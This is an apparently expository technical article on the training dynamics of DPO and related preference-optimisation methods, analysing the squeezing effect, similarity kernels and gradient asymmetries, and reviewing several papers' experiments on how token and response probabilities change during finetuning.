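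The experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat fit the theorem. The model had learned 200 fictitious authors' biographies, and in one setting the task was to make it forget 1% of them. Forgetting with gradient ascent was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically, whereas with NPO it reached a plateau and stayed there. Because the two methods differ only in the weight, this is better evidence that the weight helps than the collapse of the "unlikelihood" baseline in the original DPO paper.

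A loss with no target can still move the model in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues trained two small Llama models with NPO, collected responses from the finished models, and found that the negative update made those responses more likely at earlier checkpoints throughout training. Some agreement is expected, since the updates together produced the final model, but its consistency suggests that the training moved in a stable direction. The loss doesn't specify that direction, so it must come from the model's existing predictions and from how the network generalises.

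### In DPO, only the weight slows the push

DPO combines an SFT residual for y+ with a reversed one for y−. Consider the position where the two responses first differ. The context is the same for both, so the predicted distribution is the same too, and it cancels when one residual is subtracted from the other. With step size s and DPO weight w, an update changes the logits by

+sβw for the token in y+, −sβw for the token in y−, and 0 for every other token

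Tuan and Wang reach the same result for contexts that are similar but not identical. Neither push depends on how likely its token already is. At this position, the chosen token gets the same push at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.01, whereas SFT's push shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1.

The only brake left is w, which starts at one half. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives its rate of decline as w(1 − w) per unit of margin. To see how strong this brake is, take the simplest case, in which each response is a single token. Each update then widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 2sβw. If m is the margin after n small steps,

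m + exp(m) = 1 + 2sβ²n

With β = 0.1 and s = 1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in about 155 steps and to 0.01 in about 5,100. By then the gap is 46 nats, whereas it would be about 510 nats if the weight had stayed at 0.5. The shrinking weight thus slows the gap's growth from linear to logarithmic, as in the theorem on NPO, but doesn't stop it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this open-ended growth makes models overconfident on questions whose answers they haven't learned. They trained Mistral-7B for several epochs with a ceiling on the margin that depends on the model's uncertainty. On 22,267 factual questions, this model gave up to 35% fewer wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or higher than one trained with standard DPO. The ceiling restrains both halves of the gradient, so the experiment supports limiting the margin but doesn't show how much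 of the overconfidence comes from the negative half.

### Is the gradient larger on the rejected side?

A common explanation for DPO's problems is that its gradient acts more strongly on the rejected response than on the chosen one. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, but leaves experiments to future work.

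Let a be the probability of y+ under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let b be the same ratio for y−. The DPO loss becomes −log( a^β / (a^β + b^β) ), and its slopes are

−βw/a with respect to a, and βw/b with respect to b

The slope for y+ is b/a times as steep as the slope for y−. Feng and colleagues reason that training raises a and lowers b, so b/a is below one and the slope is steeper for the rejected response, y−.

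The derivatives are correct, but they don't support the conclusion about training. At the start of training, a and b both equal one, so the two slopes are the same size until something else makes a and b differ. If the model ranks a pair worse than the reference model does, the chosen side has the larger slope.

The more serious problem is the choice of coordinates. The slopes with respect to the log-probabilities of the two responses are −βw and βw, which are equal in size. The optimiser changes the model's parameters rather than a and b, so neither choice of coordinates affects what it does. The chain rule multiplies the slope βw/b by the gradient of b, which is b · ∇log π(y− | x), so the factors of b cancel and leave the same DPO gradient as before.

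A numerical example shows how misleading the slopes in a and b can be. Suppose y+ and y− are single tokens that each had a probability of 0.1 under the reference model. Their probabilities are now 0.2 and 0.01, and β is 0.1. The last two rows of the table give the rate of change when DPO raises the logit of y+ and lowers the logit of y− by the same small amount.

| Quantity | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
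| Slope of the loss with respect to a or b | −0.021 | 0.426 |
| Slope of the loss with respect to log-probability | −0.043 | 0.043 |
| Change in probability per unit of logit push | +0.162 | −0.012 |
| Change in log-probability per unit of logit push | +0.81 | −1.19 |

In the first row, the slope is 20 times larger for the rejected token. Yet the chosen token's probability rises about 14 times as fast as the rejected token's falls, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues conclude. The slope measures how much the loss would change per unit change in a probability, not how far training moves that probability. The rejected token's probability is only 0.01, so it can't fall much further. Its log-probability does fall somewhat faster than the chosen token's rises, because the softmax denominator grows as the chosen token's logit increases.

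Later papers repeat the argument. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) derives the same ratio and concludes that the gradient is biased towards the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, differentiate with respect to the probability of y− and warn that the factor 1/π(y− | x) causes unbounded updates as this probability approaches zero. *InfoPO* (2025) extends the warning to the parameter gradient and predicts that its norm will become extremely large.

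A small token probability can't make the update to the logits explode, because the residual for any one token has length at most √2. The DPO weight shrinks the update further as the margin grows. The gradient for the parameters could still be large if the logits were very sensitive to them, but a small probability doesn't by itself cause that sensitivity.

Cho and colleagues also show that the loss becomes very low wherever the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability. This is true because the loss depends only on the gap. But the result is about the loss's values, not the relative size of its slopes.

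The residuals also create a real asymmetry between the two gradients. After the responses diverge, their contexts differ, so the predicted distributions no longer cancel. If the model gives a chosen token a probability of 0.9, the push on that token's logit is 0.1 times βw. If it gives a rejected token a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 times βw, almost ten times as large. As training makes chosen tokens more likely and rejected ones less likely, the push on chosen tokens fades as it does in SFT, while the push on rejected tokens stays near full strength until the shared weight w shrinks both. The 1/π factor in a formula doesn't measure this imbalance, but a developer can check for it by measuring the norms of the two SFT gradients separately.

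## Where does the probability taken from a rejected response go?

When an explicit negative gradient lowers the probability of a rejected token, the other tokens together gain what it loses. Ren and Sutherland show that this gain is rarely spread evenly. If the rejected token was already unlikely, the result is a squeezing effect, in which most of the gain goes to the token that was already the most probable and many of the others lose probability too, although the loss does not directly penalize them.

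### What is certain about a single step

The analysis uses softmax regression, the simplified model from the previous section in which only the last layer learns and each context's feature vector stays fixed. It covers only the negative half of the DPO gradient. As before, a step of size s lowers the logit of the rejected token t by s(1 − p(t)) and raises the logit of every other token k by s · p(k).

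Each token's new probability is its old probability times a multiplier, the exponential of the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. This sum is the average of the multipliers, weighted by the old probabilities, so a token gains probability exactly when its multiplier is above the average.

Only the logit of t falls, so t has the smallest multiplier and must lose probability. The most probable of the other tokens has the largest multiplier, so it must gain probability. Both results hold for any step size and any starting distribution. Ren and Sutherland give a slightly longer proof, which compares each token's logit change with every other token's. The multipliers of the remaining tokens can be above or below the average, so those tokens can gain or lose probability.

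The table shows how one step of size 1 changes the four tokens from the previous section, first when the step lowers D and then, from the same starting point, when it lowers A.

| Token | Start | Multiplier when lowering D | Result | Multiplier when lowering A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2.01 | 0.806 | 0.74 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.140 | 1.22 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.050 | 1.08 | 0.100 |
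| D | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 1.02 | 0.023 |
| Average | | 1.75 | | 0.87 | |

Lowering D reduces the probabilities of B and C, even though their logits rise. A's probability rises by 0.106, but only 0.016 of that comes from D, whose probability was already low. The other 85% comes from B and C. Lowering A instead raises the probabilities of all three other tokens.

Ren explains why the most probable token gains probability. Training can make D less likely by lowering its logit or by raising other logits, which increases the softmax denominator. Lowering D's logit by 0.1 reduces its log-probability by about 0.098. Raising A's logit by 0.1 reduces D's log-probability by 0.070, while raising C's by the same amount reduces it by only 0.008. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on D's log-probability, so A's logit rises most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the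 same proportionality for negative updates in reinforcement learning.

### What usually happens to the other tokens

For a small step, the rule from the previous section applies in reverse. A token k other than t gains probability if

p(k) + p(t) > S, where S is again the sum of the squares of all the probabilities

In the example, S is 0.54. When the step lowers D, the left-hand side is 0.72 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.10 for C. Only A's value exceeds S, so only A gains probability.

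The rule helps show when the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe apply. They observe that likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and that the effect is stronger if the distribution is peaked or the rejected token is already unlikely. They support these trends with approximate arguments and simulations, not general proofs.

There is no squeezing when all tokens start with equal probability. If all four begin at 0.25, one step reduces the rejected token to 0.109 and raises each of the others to 0.297. There is also no squeezing, at least at first, when the rejected token is the most probable one, because S can't exceed the largest probability and so every other token satisfies the condition. But if one token has nearly all the probability and an unlikely token is rejected, S is close to 1 and only the top token gains.

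Ren and Sutherland's claim in the last trend that the top token gains more when the rejected token is less likely needs a qualification. In the four-token example, A rises to 0.877 if the step lowers B, but only to 0.806 if it lowers D, because B has more probability to lose. The share of A's gain that comes from tokens the loss doesn't mention is much larger for the unlikely target: 85% when the step lowers D and 19% when it lowers B.

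Repeating the step on D makes the imbalance worse.

| Token | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.806 | 0.894 | 0.951 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| D (rejected) | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

The second and third steps take only 0.004 from D but 0.140 from B and C. By then, training against D does almost nothing except concentrate the distribution on A.

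Repeatedly lowering A eventually causes squeezing too. B overtakes A on the third step, and by the fourth, B has reached 0.79 and both C and D are losing probability. Squeezing therefore starts later when the rejected token begins with a high probability, but it still happens if training continues for long enough.

Ren extends this to updates on several tokens in the same context, which are common because a prompt usually has more than one good continuation. He concludes that positive gradients scatter probability and negative gradients unite it. In the four-token example, one SFT step each on B, C and D, in that order, gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.09. One negative step each on the same three tokens gives 0.984, 0.011, 0.004 and 0.001. The SFT steps raise the probabilities of different tokens, whereas all three negative steps raise the probability of A.

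### Simulations with 50 and 1,000 classes

Ren and Sutherland tested the argument on a softmax regression with 50 classes, five features and a learning rate of 0.5. They compared the predicted distribution before and after one update, and simulated the negative gradient by reversing the sign of the learning rate.

| Starting distribution | Update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | SFT on class 21 | Class 21 rises and the others fall |
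| Nearly flat, about 0.02 per class | Lower class 42 | Its lost probability spreads evenly over the other classes |
| Peaked on classes 5 to 11 | Lower class 11, the most probable | Classes 6, 9 and 10 gain, and the rest hardly change |
| Same peaked distribution | Lower class 42, at about 0.00001 | Class 11 gains a lot, and all the others fall |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the target, with the same starting weights and learning rate. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gain probability in one row and lose much of it in the other. In the last row, class 42 started with a probability of only 0.00001, so virtually all of class 11's large gain must have come from classes that the update did not target.

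A further run with 1,000 classes showed the same pattern more strongly. Ren and Sutherland infer that the effect would be non-negligible in language models even at small learning rates, because their vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens. This inference is weak because, as they note, the larger simulation may also have had a larger effective step, which depends on the length of the feature vector. The rule for small steps contains the probabilities but not the number of classes, so a large vocabulary matters only if it changes the distribution, for example by adding many very unlikely tokens.

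*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) repeated all five cases. For an unlikely target, it reports extreme squeezing but also an update that "effectively freezes", with a change of only about 0.000003. Both can be true if nearly all the probability was on one class from the start, because that class can gain almost nothing while the others can still become many times less likely. If A has a probability of 0.9999, a step of size 1 against an unlikely token divides the probability of every other token by at least about 2.7, yet A gains less than 0.0001. The steep fall in the other tokens would be visible in a plot of log-probabilities but not in a plot of probabilities.

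### Squeezing as growth along high-curvature directions

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also assumes fixed features and describes the same process in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the logits move. For softmax, the curvature is a matrix H with p(k)(1 − p(k)) on the diagonal and −p(j)p(k) elsewhere.

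Multiplying H by a small change in the logits gives the resulting change in the probabilities. The residual is the probabilities minus a fixed one-hot target, so it changes by the same amount. An SFT step moves the logits by −s times the residual, and an explicit negative step moves them by +s times the residual. For small steps, therefore,

new residual ≈ (I − sH) · residual, for SFT

new residual ≈ (I + sH) · residual, for an explicit negative step

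Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the residual unchanged, and the error is of order s².

Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only rescales it, by a factor λ. SFT therefore multiplies the residual's component along that eigenvector by 1 − sλ, and an explicit negative step multiplies it by 1 + sλ. The residual shrinks fastest under SFT, and grows fastest under the negative step, in the directions where the curvature λ is highest.

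In the four-token example, the three nonzero values of λ are about 0.33, 0.11 and 0.03. The direction with the highest curvature is (0.77, −0.62, −0.13, −0.03), so movement along it raises A and lowers the other tokens, mainly B. When a negative step lowers D, growth along this direction accounts for about 87% of A's initial rise.

Luo and colleagues also ran a three-class simulation with 1,000 features. They first trained on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then applied a negative gradient to class 1. The residual grew quickly along both available directions. Class 0 gained probability, while classes 1 and 2 both lost it.

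The growth along high-curvature directions, which they call the root cause of squeezing, is better understood as another description of the same softmax calculation, since H depends only on the current probabilities and the equation for the residual gives the same rule for which tokens gain. The curvature account also holds only for small steps, whereas the two guarantees hold for steps of any size. Its advantages are that it describes how all the tokens change at once and suggests a remedy, sharpness-aware training, which takes curvature into account.

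When a distribution is so peaked that one token has nearly all the probability, every entry of H is close to zero, so the residual almost stops changing. This is the apparent freeze that Mouiche and Bahi observed. High curvature requires at least two tokens with substantial probability, such as A and B in the example.

### If both responses share a context, the effect cancels

DPO always combines the push against the rejected response y− with a push toward the preferred response y+. If y+ and y− are single tokens after the same prompt, the terms that contain the predicted distribution cancel, so the update raises the logit of y+ and lowers the logit of y− by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The same cancellation occurs at the first token where two longer responses differ.

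The table shows the result when each of these two logits moves by 1.

| Token | Start | B chosen, D rejected | D chosen, B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.771 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.408 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.060 |

With B chosen and D rejected, the most probable token loses probability, so there is no squeezing. A and C each lose 25%. If the roles of B and D are reversed, A and C each gain 10%. In both cases, the tokens outside the pair keep the same probabilities relative to each other, because their logits stay the same and only the softmax denominator changes.

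The cancellation seriously limits the argument, because the proofs establish squeezing for the negative half alone, not for DPO as a whole. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this in the appendix and leave the interaction between the two halves to future work, though they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar.

The cancellation result has a limit of its own, since it assumes that the feature vector stays fixed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analyse what happens when training changes the feature vector as well as the last layer. The last layer contains one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the feature vector. For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves the feature vector in the direction

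(vector of y+) − (vector of y−)

Other tokens whose vectors point in this direction therefore gain relative to the rest.

Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate of each word's vector represents agreement and the second represents how typical the word is as a direct answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−1, −1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), so the disagreement that the two words share disappears. Moving the feature vector in this direction raises the logit of "Yes" exactly as much as that of "No". Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply increased the probability of "Yes". Probability can therefore move to an unintended token even if the squeezing terms cancel, and which token gains then depends on the tokens' vectors as well as on which token was already likely.

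Even with fixed features, an update at one position can affect others, because all positions use the same last layer. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses responses that differ only in their last token. If their shared beginning is long enough, the effects on the earlier tokens can make both responses more likely or both less likely.

### Squeezing returns after the responses diverge

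Most responses are longer than one token, and once the chosen and rejected responses differ at one token, every later token has a different context. In Ren's example, the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". He writes that the gradients fully cancel only at the first token, which is "I" in both. At the second position, the context is still the same, so DPO moves only the logits of "think" and "don't". From the third position onwards, contexts that begin "I don't" directly receive only the negative half of the update, and those that begin "I think" receive only the positive half.

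Training on one context still influences predictions in the other. The similarity kernel measures that influence by comparing how the logits in the two contexts depend on the model's parameters. In softmax regression with fixed features, it is the inner product of the two feature vectors. If the two vectors are very similar, the positive half can offset much of the squeezing caused by the negative half.

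The table illustrates this for a context after the rejected text. In this example, the model predicts the same four probabilities in both contexts, and the feature vectors have equal length. DPO raises B in the chosen context and lowers D in the rejected one, with a step size of 1. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

| Similarity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
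| 1 | 0.526 | 0.408 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.252 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.179 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.806 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

The first row shows the complete cancellation described earlier, and the last shows the negative half alone. Between them, squeezing gradually returns, and A starts to gain probability once the similarity falls below about 0.45.

Real contexts probably fall between these extremes. Razin and colleagues computed inner products between the feature vectors of chosen and rejected responses for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found that over 99% were positive. Some offset is therefore likely, although a positive inner product can be too small to prevent squeezing. The predicted distributions also differ between contexts, so the terms wouldn't cancel exactly even if the feature vectors were nearly parallel.

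The exposed tokens need not be the ones that make a response bad. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that in structured outputs such as JSON records, they can include punctuation and field names that are identical in both responses. The push on such a token starts out small if the model assigns it a high probability, but an unlikely token in the rejected response gets nearly the full push and causes the squeezing described above.

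Squeezing also first affects contexts that the model may rarely produce. If a rejected response came from a source other than the model, a sharper distribution halfway through it has little direct effect on what the model writes, because the model seldom reaches that point. According to Ren, how far the effect spreads to other contexts depends on how severe the squeezing is, how similar those contexts are, and how confident the model already is in them.

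The tokens that gain probability do not necessarily form a good response. Each is only the most probable next token after a particular piece of text, and Ren and Sutherland point out that raising its probability reinforces what the model had already learned before DPO. They found that the most probable tokens in language models gained probability during DPO, while the responses they tracked became less likely.

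## What happens to the probabilities of whole responses during training?

The calculations so far concerned single tokens, but each training update also changes the model's predictions for thousands of other texts. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for these side effects and then tracked 14 kinds of text during SFT and DPO. SFT made some kinds more likely and others less likely, while DPO eventually made nearly all of them less likely, including the chosen responses.

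### How an update on one text changes another

Suppose that a gradient step trains the model on an input xu with the target yu, and we want to know how the predictions for another input xo change. For a single predicted token and a small learning rate η,

change in log π( · | xo) ≈ −η · A(xo) · K(xo, xu) · G(xu, yu)

The left-hand side is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The formula follows from the chain rule. The step changes the parameters by −η times the gradient of the loss, and this gradient is the residual G backpropagated from the logits to the parameters. The new parameters change the logits for xo, which in turn change the log-probabilities. The formula's error is of order η².

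The factors are easiest to read from right to left. G, the residual of the training example, determines which logits the loss pushes and how strongly.

K is the similarity kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per token. The entry in row j and column k is the inner product of the gradient of logit j for xo and the gradient of logit k for xu, both taken with respect to the model's parameters. If the entry is large and positive, a step that lowers logit k for xu also lowers logit j for xo. In softmax regression with fixed features, the diagonal entries all equal the inner product of the feature vectors of xo and xu, and the other entries are zero.

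The matrix A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the probability-weighted average change, as in the earlier rule for small steps. It equals I − 1πᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. In his thesis, Ren calls the three factors normalization (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G).

Suppose we take one SFT step on C with η = 0.1 in the context from the earlier sections, where the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose also that in another context the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and that the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors is 0.5.

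| Token | Residual in the training context | Logit change in the other context | Change in log-probability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.035 | −0.017 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.010 | +0.008 |
| C (target) | −0.92 | +0.046 | +0.064 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.001 | +0.017 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.018, and subtracting it from each entry in the third column gives the last column, which differs from the exact changes by about 0.0003. C becomes more likely in a context where the model never trained on it.

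Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Images of 4 and 9 look alike, so training on either digit also raises that digit's probability for images of the other. By the end of training, the network gives images of 4 a noticeably higher probability of being a 9 than of being most other digits.

### From single tokens to whole responses

In a language model, the prediction for each token depends on the tokens before it. Under teacher forcing those tokens are fixed, so one can treat the prompt and the response together as a single input with many predictions. Each token of the training response then has its own residual, and each pair of positions, one in the observed text and one in the training text, has its own kernel. The change at position m of the observed text is a sum over the positions l of the training response:

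change at position m ≈ −η · A(m) · Σ K(m, l) · G(l)

To get the change for a whole response, take the entry for the actual token at each position and add them up.

The kernel now depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so the formula can describe how training on y+ changes the probability of a different answer to the same question. Ren and Sutherland warn that the formula doesn't directly cover reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO, because it assumes teacher forcing, unless their implementation also uses it.

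For DPO, the two halves of the gradient give two sums, each with its own kernel and residual:

change at position m ≈ −η · A(m) · ( Σ K⁺(m, l) · G⁺(l) − Σ K⁻(m, l) · G⁻(l) )

K⁺ measures how similar the observed text is to the chosen response y+, and K⁻ measures its similarity to the rejected response y−. G⁺ and G⁻ are the SFT residuals for y+ and y−, each multiplied by β and the DPO weight w.

This formula suggests that the probability of a paraphrase of y+ should increase relative to that of a paraphrase of y−, and that the probability of a text resembling neither should change little. It gives no obvious reason for all three probabilities to fall.

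### Does the similarity kernel stay stable?

The formula describes one step, but training takes thousands, and the kernel changes along the way. Ren and Sutherland therefore assume that the relative influence of a training example on different texts stays fairly stable. If training on an example affects text P more than text Q early on, it should still do so later. This assumption is weaker than the usual one in kernel theory, that the kernel itself hardly changes.

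They checked the assumption directly on the digit classifier by computing the kernel for every pair among 200 images, 20 of each digit, at each of about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The first 30 or so epochs were messy. After that, the size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits by how strongly they affected each other was mostly stable. The kernel also changed much more slowly late in training, the phase that most resembles finetuning.

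A language model has too many tokens and parameters for this calculation. A 200-token training response and a 200-token observed one give 40,000 pairs of positions, each with a matrix that has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland instead divided the squared size of the observed change in log-probabilities by the squared sizes of A and G, which gives a lower bound on the squared size of ηK. This bound changed fairly smoothly during both SFT and DPO, which supports the assumption but doesn't establish it, because the kernel can change while the bound stays steady. The bound is also calculated from the same probability changes that the kernel is supposed to explain.

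Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, computed a proxy of this kind while training a vision-language model, which takes images and text, with a modified form of DPO. The proxy rose over 500 epochs. They attribute the rise mostly to growth in A, which gets larger as predictions become more concentrated. But A is in the denominator of Ren and Sutherland's formula, so its growth would lower the proxy, and the shrinking residual better explains the rise. A general rise is still compatible with stable relative influence if the proxy rises by about the same proportion for all texts.

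### What the experiments tracked

Ren and Sutherland ran their 2024 experiments on four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. All six were small even at the time. They trained the models on 5,000 random pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, or UltraFeedback. SFT used only the prompts and the chosen responses.

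For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared a set of texts to score after each prompt:

- the chosen and rejected responses, and the model's own answer from before finetuning
- paraphrases of both responses, some by the model itself and some by ChatGPT, which either kept the meaning and changed the wording or kept the format and changed the meaning
- chosen responses to other prompts, from both the training set and the test set
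- an unrelated English sentence
- the words of y+ in random order, and the words of an unrelated sentence in random order

After every 25 updates on batches of four examples, they computed the log-probability of each text by teacher forcing and averaged it over the 500 prompts. These fixed texts are a tiny sample of what a model could write, but they range from good answers to nonsense, and most never appear in training.

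### SFT raises some responses and lowers others

The table summarizes the results for SFT, which followed the same broad pattern in all the models they compared.

| Text scored after the prompt | Log-probability during SFT on y+ |
|---|---|
| y+ | Rises throughout |
| Chosen responses to other training prompts | Rise throughout, more slowly than y+ |
| y−, ChatGPT's paraphrases of y+, chosen responses to test prompts, unrelated English sentences | Rise slightly, then fall |
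| Words in random order | Fall throughout |

Ren and Sutherland explain the third row by the pattern described earlier, in which the upward pull on similar texts fades as the model learns y+ and the downward pressure from normalisation takes over. Two other results support the idea that similarity matters. The probabilities of the unrelated sentences, mostly descriptive statements, started to fall earlier than those of the chosen responses to test prompts, whose question-and-answer style is closer to y+. When the researchers trained on y− instead, the paraphrases of y− became the ones whose probabilities held up better.

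The downward pressure needs a more careful explanation than the paper's, which is that the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. In one run, the log-probability of the preferred response y+ rose from about −130 to −90. Even at −90, its probability is only about 10⁻³⁹, so its gain takes practically nothing from other responses. The competition has to happen at individual tokens, where one continuation can take a substantial share of the probability from others.

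Their explanation for the scrambled text also seems doubtful. They expect the kernel between this text and y+ to be very small, so that only the downward pressure remains. But the formula multiplies the whole update by the kernel, including the part that lowers other tokens, so a kernel of zero would mean no change. Their own proxy suggests that training on ordinary language has a strong negative effect on scrambled text. A more consistent explanation is that training on fluent text raises the logits of fluent continuations even after a scrambled beginning, which makes scrambled continuations less likely.

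Two texts can also be similar under the kernel without being similar in meaning. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on different kinds of text, texts written by ChatGPT strongly influenced each other regardless of topic. They suggest that the model picks up on phrases characteristic of ChatGPT.

The second row of the table may help explain one kind of hallucination. Suppose that the training data contain question 1 with answer 1 and question 2 with answer 2. SFT never pairs question 1 with answer 2, yet it makes answer 2 more likely after question 1. Training on answer 1 contributes to this increase because the two answers are somewhat similar, and training on answer 2 after question 2 adds to it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why a finetuned model may answer one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is based on probabilities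 under teacher forcing, not on mistakes in answers that the model wrote.

### DPO eventually lowers nearly everything

During DPO, the probabilities of all these responses fell, at rates ordered as the formula suggests. The rejected response y− fell fastest, because the negative half of the gradient acts on it directly. Its paraphrases came next, then the paraphrases of the chosen response, and the chosen response itself fell most slowly. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses grew throughout, so training was going well by the measure that DPO optimises.

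But almost every curve fell. In several models, the probability of y+ rose at first and then fell too. In a run that used similar learning rates for SFT and DPO, the probabilities of the tracked texts fell much faster once DPO began.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the log probability of the most likely next token at each position along the chosen response, y+, and added these values up. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, more than the log probability of y+ had risen during SFT. If the responses had 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

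This sum measures how concentrated the model's predictions are along y+. It is often described as the probability of the model's greedy continuation, which is slightly misleading. A program writes a greedy continuation by feeding each top token back into the model. Here the context is always the text of y+, so the top tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence.

The result fits the squeezing effect. It also helps explain the degenerate text that models sometimes produce after too much DPO, since a model with very concentrated predictions can easily get stuck repeating a phrase.

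Still, the case for squeezing is less direct than Ren and Sutherland suggest. Squeezing and the ordinary push against y− both reach other texts through the same kernel. Ren and Sutherland argue that the kernel weakens the push too much for it to explain, by itself, such rapid falls in the probabilities of other texts. But updates on y− can concentrate probability along y+ only if the kernel between the two is fairly large, and in that case the ordinary push could also cause some of the falls.

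The longer the SFT stage before DPO, the more steeply the responses' probabilities fell once DPO began. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in both stages. They argue that long SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes y− less likely, which are the conditions for strong squeezing. A simpler possible explanation for y+ is that the model has partly memorised the chosen responses after ten passes over the same 5,000 examples, so they have more probability to lose. Memorisation doesn't explain why the probabilities of the unrelated texts also fell faster.

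### The 3D-properties experiments

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in *3D-Properties*. They report a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, and degradation, in which DPO stops improving the chosen responses and only suppresses the rejected ones. They also report dispersion, in which chosen and rejected responses both lose probability to responses outside the dataset.

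The first experiment used a toy model, a three-layer network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. Each of the eight responses in the data started with a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each unseen one. During training, the chosen responses rose to about 0.6 and then declined, while the rejected ones fell towards zero and the unseen ones gained probability.

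This is almost the reverse of squeezing, because the most likely response lost probability late in training and two responses that had started out very unlikely gained it. The chosen response's decline must come from the network's trainable layers, through kernel entries that link different prompts or different responses. The softmax alone can't explain it, because each response in the toy model is a single output. If every prompt had its own logits, the squeezing terms would cancel, as they do for single tokens after the same prompt, and the chosen response could only become more likely.

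Yan and colleagues base their explanation on the slopes of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, as Feng and colleagues did, and their argument has the same flaw. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for the two responses have the same scale at the level of tokens, though they maintain that the imbalance returns over whole sequences.

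In more informative tests on real language models, they trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one epoch on mathematics problems. For both models, the chosen responses were either the 33B model's best attempts or the dataset's solutions. The rejected responses were either the 33B model's worst attempts or answers from a weaker Qwen model. The table shows how much the average log-probability per token changed.

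| Source of y+ | Source of y− | 13B: y+ | 13B: y− | 33B: y+ | 33B: y− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The rejected responses became less likely in every case, but the chosen ones did so only in the first row. Most of these runs therefore didn't show the joint decline that the third property describes. It was also absent from the last row, even though both responses came from outside sources, as they did where Ren and Sutherland found the decline. Longer training may explain part of the difference. Ren and Sutherland's curves often cover six epochs or more, and in several of their models the probability of y+ also rose at first.

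Here too, a model could improve while y+ fell. On two sets of mathematics problems, the share of the 13B model's answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% with the data in the first row, where y+ fell. It dropped to 26.8% with the data in the last row, where y+ rose most.

### A larger vision-language model

Zhang and colleagues used plain DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model than any in the other two studies, on 10,000 simple image-captioning examples. They compared its predictions on 1,000 fixed examples before and after training.

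The total variation distance between the two sets of predictions was about 0.45, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The top token often ended up with more than 80% of the probability. The model also became overconfident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy, roughly doubled from 0.12 to 0.25.

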